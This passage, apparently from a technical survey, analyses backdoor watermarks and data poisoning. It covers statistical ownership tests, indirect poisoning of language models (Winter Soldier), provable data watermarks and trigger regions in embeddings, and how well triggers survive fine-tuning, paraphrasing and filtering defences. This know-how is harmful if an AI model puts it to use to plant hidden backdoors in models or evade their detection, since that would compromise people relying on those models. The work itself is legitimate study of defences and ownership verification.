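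A trigger that fails against a trusted word list may work when the same software computes the list from poisoned mail, so researchers testing a defence should report which data the reduction step used.

A compromise is to fit the step twice, once on old trusted data and once on current data, and examine the differences. This is easy for word lists, because a person can read the new words and check which emails introduced them. The old data should stay the same in every comparison, because small changes can add up. In the gradual attack on network traffic, each week's volume was only 5% above the previous week's, but the total increase after three weeks was about 16%.

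The owner of a downloaded encoder usually can't refit it and may not know what text it learned from. They could add rare words one at a time to a set of clean texts and look for any word that moves the outputs unusually far in the same direction. This search might find a trigger such as "cobalt", but it would probably miss one made of several common words.

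## Watermarks planted in text to prove ownership

Data owners can also plant a trigger as a watermark, to detect whether someone trained a model on their data without permission. Experiments on these watermarks therefore give separate evidence about where triggers work.

### Marking the data and testing the model

*Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) defines a backdoor watermark as ordinary dirty-label poisoning paired with a procedure that checks whether a suspect model shows the expected backdoor.

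Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, make that decision with a hypothesis test. The owner can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. They take $m$ examples from outside the target class, submit each one with and without the mark, and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the target label. If these are $P_w$ with the mark and $P_b$ without it, a paired t-test checks whether, on average,

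$$P_w > P_b + \tau$$

The margin $\tau$ allows for marks that would shift any model's answer, such as the word "wonderful" added to a film review. Li and colleagues used $\tau = 0.2$ and $m = 100$. For models that return only labels, they used a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks.

They also prove how well the mark has to work. If unmarked examples always get a probability below $\beta$, the owner can claim the data at significance level $\alpha$ when

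$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W - \beta - \tau) > t_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{W - W^2}$$

where $W$ is the share of marked inputs that the model assigns to the target label and $t_{1-\alpha}$ is a quantile of the t-distribution. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1\%$ and their settings, $W$ must be about 42%. With no margin it must be about 20%, and with 1,000 queries instead of 100 about 12.5%. Few attackers would want a backdoor that works one time in eight.

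The difference matters for classifiers that count words. In the earlier calculation with strong regularisation, 100 mislabelled reviews gave "cobalt" a weight of only 0.8. Adding the word to a typical negative review raises its predicted probability of being positive from 12% to about 23%, so the attack fails. An owner who can see the probabilities and sets $\tau$ to zero would still detect the rise easily. But if the selection step has dropped "cobalt", the probabilities with and without the word are identical, and the owner can't detect the watermark with any number of queries.

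### Results on text, graphs and images

Li and colleagues marked 10% of the training examples in six datasets and trained two types of neural network on each dataset. They marked text by inserting words or sentences. They marked graphs of scientific collaborators (COLLAB) and Reddit discussions by adding a group of nodes that all connect to each other.

| Data | Share of marked inputs given the target label | Weakest p-value | Largest loss of clean accuracy (points) |
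|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 94–100% | $10^{-56}$ | 1.0 |
| ImageNet images (200 classes) | 83–100% | $10^{-23}$ | 1.4 |
| IMDb film reviews | 99.8–100% | $10^{-39}$ | 2.2 |
| DBpedia entries (14 classes) | 99.9–100% | $10^{-111}$ | 0.3 |
| COLLAB graphs | 99.4–100% | $10^{-43}$ | 1.4 |
| Reddit graphs | 99.8–100% | $10^{-64}$ | 6.6 |

The p-values come from the test that uses probabilities. When Li and colleagues tested models that had never seen the marked data, or tested with the wrong mark, the p-values were about 1. This control, which many attack papers lack, shows that the marks had almost no effect without poisoning. On IMDb, 20 queries were enough for a p-value of about $10^{-12}$.

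Triggers worked at least as well in text and graphs as in images. Each graph node had only one feature, its number of connections, although a whole graph has many nodes and possible connections. Both text models read the words in order, so the experiment didn't test a filter that keeps selected word counts.

He and colleagues' word filter can probably find a watermark word easily when 10% of the data is marked with it and given wrong labels. Other removal methods did less well. Fine-tuning on clean data left the watermark's success rate above 60% even on ImageNet, where it worked best. A defence that looks for poisoned examples during training found the marks in images but missed them in text and graphs.

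### A secret that the training data doesn't contain

Companies can filter a language model's output to stop it from repeating training text, which would also hide a watermark that the model had memorised. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Winter Soldier* with *indirect poisoning*. The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens, but leaves this sequence out of the dataset. The owner then searches for other texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as the secret sequence would.

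If $g_s$ is the gradient from training on the secret and $g_i$ is the gradient from poisoned text $i$, the search maximises

$$\cos\left(g_s,\ \sum_i g_i\right)$$

Tokens are discrete, so the search adjusts the probability of each token at each position and finally draws actual tokens from the result.

To test a model, the owner submits the secret prompt and counts a hit for each token of the secret response that is among the model's $\ell$ most likely predictions. If the model was not trained on the data, a random token has a chance of $\ell/V$ of being a hit, for a vocabulary of size $V$. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, so the owner can calculate an exact p-value. With $V = 49{,}136$ and $\ell = 20$, the chance per token is 0.04%, and only 5 hits out of 20 secret tokens give a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-13}$.

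Bouaziz and colleagues trained models from scratch with 0.003% of the tokens poisoned. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secrets with five-token responses, the p-value was about $10^{-55}$. A simpler method, which planted pairs of tokens from the prompt and the response, gave a much weaker p-value of 0.0016. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Larger models learned the secrets better. The top 20 predictions included 20% of the tokens at 135 million parameters, 80% at 360 million and 100% at 1.4 billion. Further training on a billion clean tokens made no difference.

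In another test, the dataset grew from 5 billion to 20 billion tokens while the amount of poison stayed constant. The share of hits fell only from 25% to 20%, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that poisoning requires a near-constant number of documents as datasets grow.

Bouaziz and colleagues write that the poisoned texts share no n-grams (runs of tokens) with the secret sequence, but the sample they print contains fragments such as "fulfil evolved" and "Hop Walter", which also occur in the secret. The poisoned texts are also gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier flagged every one. The exact p-value is valid only if the owner chose the secret before the model existed. Otherwise they could search for a sequence that the model happens to complete, so they would need proof of the date, such as a published hash.

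Like Wallace and colleagues' concealed attack, the method relies on shared weights. It has no obvious counterpart in a classifier that counts words, which doesn't predict sequences.

### Detecting a mark in the data itself

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, test the data for a watermark without querying a model. In their example, a company publishes driving images that it has altered so that nobody can train a good model on them. The watermark lets licensed users check that the images have been poisoned in this way.

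Each example $x$ has $d$ features between 0 and 1. The owner draws a secret key $\zeta$, a list of random +1s and −1s, and picks $q$ of the features. They move each chosen feature by $\epsilon_w$, up where the key is +1 and down where it is −1. The detector computes the score $\zeta^T x$ and compares it with a threshold. The watermark raises the score by exactly $q\epsilon_w$. The original feature values add noise because their positive and negative terms don't cancel completely.

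In *post-poisoning* watermarking, a third party marks a dataset that someone else has already poisoned. The key covers all $d$ features, so the noise grows like $\sqrt{d}$. A marked example scores higher than an unmarked one with probability above $1 - 2\omega$ if

$$q > \frac{1}{\epsilon_w}\sqrt{2d\ln\frac{1}{\omega}}$$

In *poisoning-concurrent* watermarking, one party adds both the mark and the poison. It reserves $q$ features for the mark, puts the poison in the others, and sets the key to zero there. The noise then grows only like $\sqrt{q}$, and the condition becomes

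$$q > \frac{2}{\epsilon_w^2}\ln\frac{1}{\omega}$$

This length doesn't depend on $d$, but a longer mark leaves fewer features for the poison. The theory limits the mark's length $q$ to the order of $\sqrt{d}/\epsilon_p$ to keep the poison effective, where $\epsilon_p$ is the largest change the poison makes to a feature.

These two conditions assume a separate key for each example. For a single key shared by the whole dataset, Zhu and colleagues prove bounds of the same order that hold for most examples. These bounds extend to new data if the number of examples is at least of order $d$.

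They tested both schemes on CIFAR-10 ($d = 3{,}072$) with a clean-label backdoor, changing pixel values by at most 16/255, or about 6% of their range. "Detection" is the chance that a marked image scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Mark length $q$ | Detection, post-poisoning | Attack success, post-poisoning | Detection, concurrent | Attack success, concurrent |
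|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 93% | 0.93 | 91% |
| 500 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.997 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92% | 0.999 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 | 10% |

In the concurrent scheme, the backdoor collapsed once the watermark took up most of the image. If each pixel value can change by at most 6.3%, a trigger spread over $k$ values has a length of at most $0.063\sqrt{k}$. This limit is 3.5 with all 3,072 values, 2.1 with the 1,072 left when the watermark uses $q = 2{,}000$, and 0.5 with the last 72. Shorter triggers are harder to learn, so having many dimensions helps an attacker who has to keep each change small, which isn't necessary with a visible sticker.

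Zhu and colleagues also tested BERT on film review sentences. At $q = 400$, the post-poisoning scheme had a detection score of 0.93 and an attack success rate of 96%, while the concurrent scheme had 0.998 and 91%. Words can't be changed by a small fraction such as 6%, so the mark was presumably added to the embeddings. An owner who publishes plain text couldn't apply it in this form.

### What the bounds imply for a small table

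The mark can't cover more features than the data has. Setting $q = d$ in either condition gives the same minimum:

$$d > \frac{2\ln(1/\omega)}{\epsilon_w^2}$$

With $\epsilon_w = 16/255$ and $\omega = 5\%$, this is about 1,522 features. A table with only 30 columns would need $\epsilon_w > 0.45$, so the owner would have to move every value by more than 45% of its column's range. If ages run from 17 to 90, that is about 33 years.

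Even these figures are too low for raw features. The proof assumes that changing one entry of the key changes the score by at most 1, but switching an entry from −1 to +1 can change it by 2 when the feature equals 1. The stated constants hold if the owner first subtracts ½ from every feature. Otherwise the minimum is four times as large, at about 6,088 features, and the 30-column table needs changes of 89%. The growth with $d$ is the same in both cases.

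The mark worked well on CIFAR-10 even though it has fewer than 6,088 features. The conditions are sufficient for detection, but Zhu and colleagues leave open what is necessary. As a rough estimate for a small table, suppose it has 30 independent columns, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise in the score then has a standard deviation of about 1.1, and marking every column adds $30\epsilon_w$ to the score. A detection rate of 0.95 requires changing each value by about 8.5% of the range, compared with 0.85% for 3,000 such columns. Having few dimensions therefore makes a mark harder to hide, but by far less than the guarantee suggests.

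This applies to recognising a single row. An owner who knows the average score of clean data can average the scores of 1,000 suspect rows, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 32. The changes could then be smaller by the same factor.

The minimum of 1,522 features also does not apply to backdoors, because a mark can be detectable in data without any model learning it. Zhu and colleagues marked CIFAR-10 images that contained no poison, and at $q = 1{,}000$ the detector reached 0.993. A mark that appears on every image, whatever its label, does not help predict labels, so a classifier gains nothing by learning it as a trigger. A model can also learn a mark that is far too small for the guarantee to cover. Pleiter and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small table by changing one column in 37 rows.

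### Trigger regions in four dimensions

*RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger in a space with only four dimensions. The method is meant to protect companies that sell text embeddings. A thief can buy embeddings for many texts and train a copy of the company's model on them, so the company marks some of the embeddings it returns.

The company first uses principal component analysis to project each embedding onto four dimensions. Four secret planes at right angles to each other divide this space into $2^4 = 16$ regions, and the company picks about 20% of them, or three, as trigger regions. If a text's embedding $e$ falls in trigger region $r$, the customer receives

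$$e' = \frac{0.8\,e + 0.2\,w_r}{\|0.8\,e + 0.2\,w_r\|}$$

where $w_r$ is the embedding of a text chosen for that region. To test a suspect model, the company checks whether its embeddings of texts from region $r$ are closer to $w_r$ than its embeddings of other texts are.

Yang and colleagues used BERT to copy an OpenAI embedding model and tried several ways to remove the watermark. The table gives upper limits on the p-value for sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and emails from a spam dataset (Enron).

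| What the thief does | SST-2 | Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Paraphrases the texts with a translation model | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Paraphrases the texts with GPT-4o mini | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Shifts the embedding's dimensions by 100 places | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Keeps only the first 1,024 dimensions | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Clusters the embeddings and removes suspicious components | 0.05 | $10^{-4}$ |

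Paraphrasing defeated two older watermarks based on trigger words on SST-2 because it often removed those words. Paraphrasing rarely changes a text's meaning enough to move it to another region. A third watermark, which transforms every embedding, survived paraphrasing but failed when the thief shifted or removed dimensions.

The weaker results need caution because Yang and colleagues report the smallest p-value across all trigger regions. With three independent tests, an innocent model has a 14% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The main comparisons also omit a model trained on unmarked embeddings. Texts from the same region have related meanings, so some could be closer to $w_r$ even without a watermark.

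The projection seems to help. Without it, the difference in similarity on SST-2 fell from 11.9 to 5.5 percentage points, and the clustering attack removed the watermark. Yang and colleagues suggest that the projection spreads texts more evenly over the regions. A neural network can apparently learn a trigger whose condition depends on four numbers. But only the condition is low-dimensional, because the copied model still reads the full text and learns from full-width embeddings.

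The trigger regions also cover perhaps a fifth of ordinary texts. The company can tolerate this because it changes each embedding only slightly, but an attacker who made a spam filter misclassify a fifth of all mail would soon be noticed. *RegionMarker* differs from a poisoning attack by an outsider because the company that runs the service inserts the mark, chooses the projection and controls every embedding the thief trains on.
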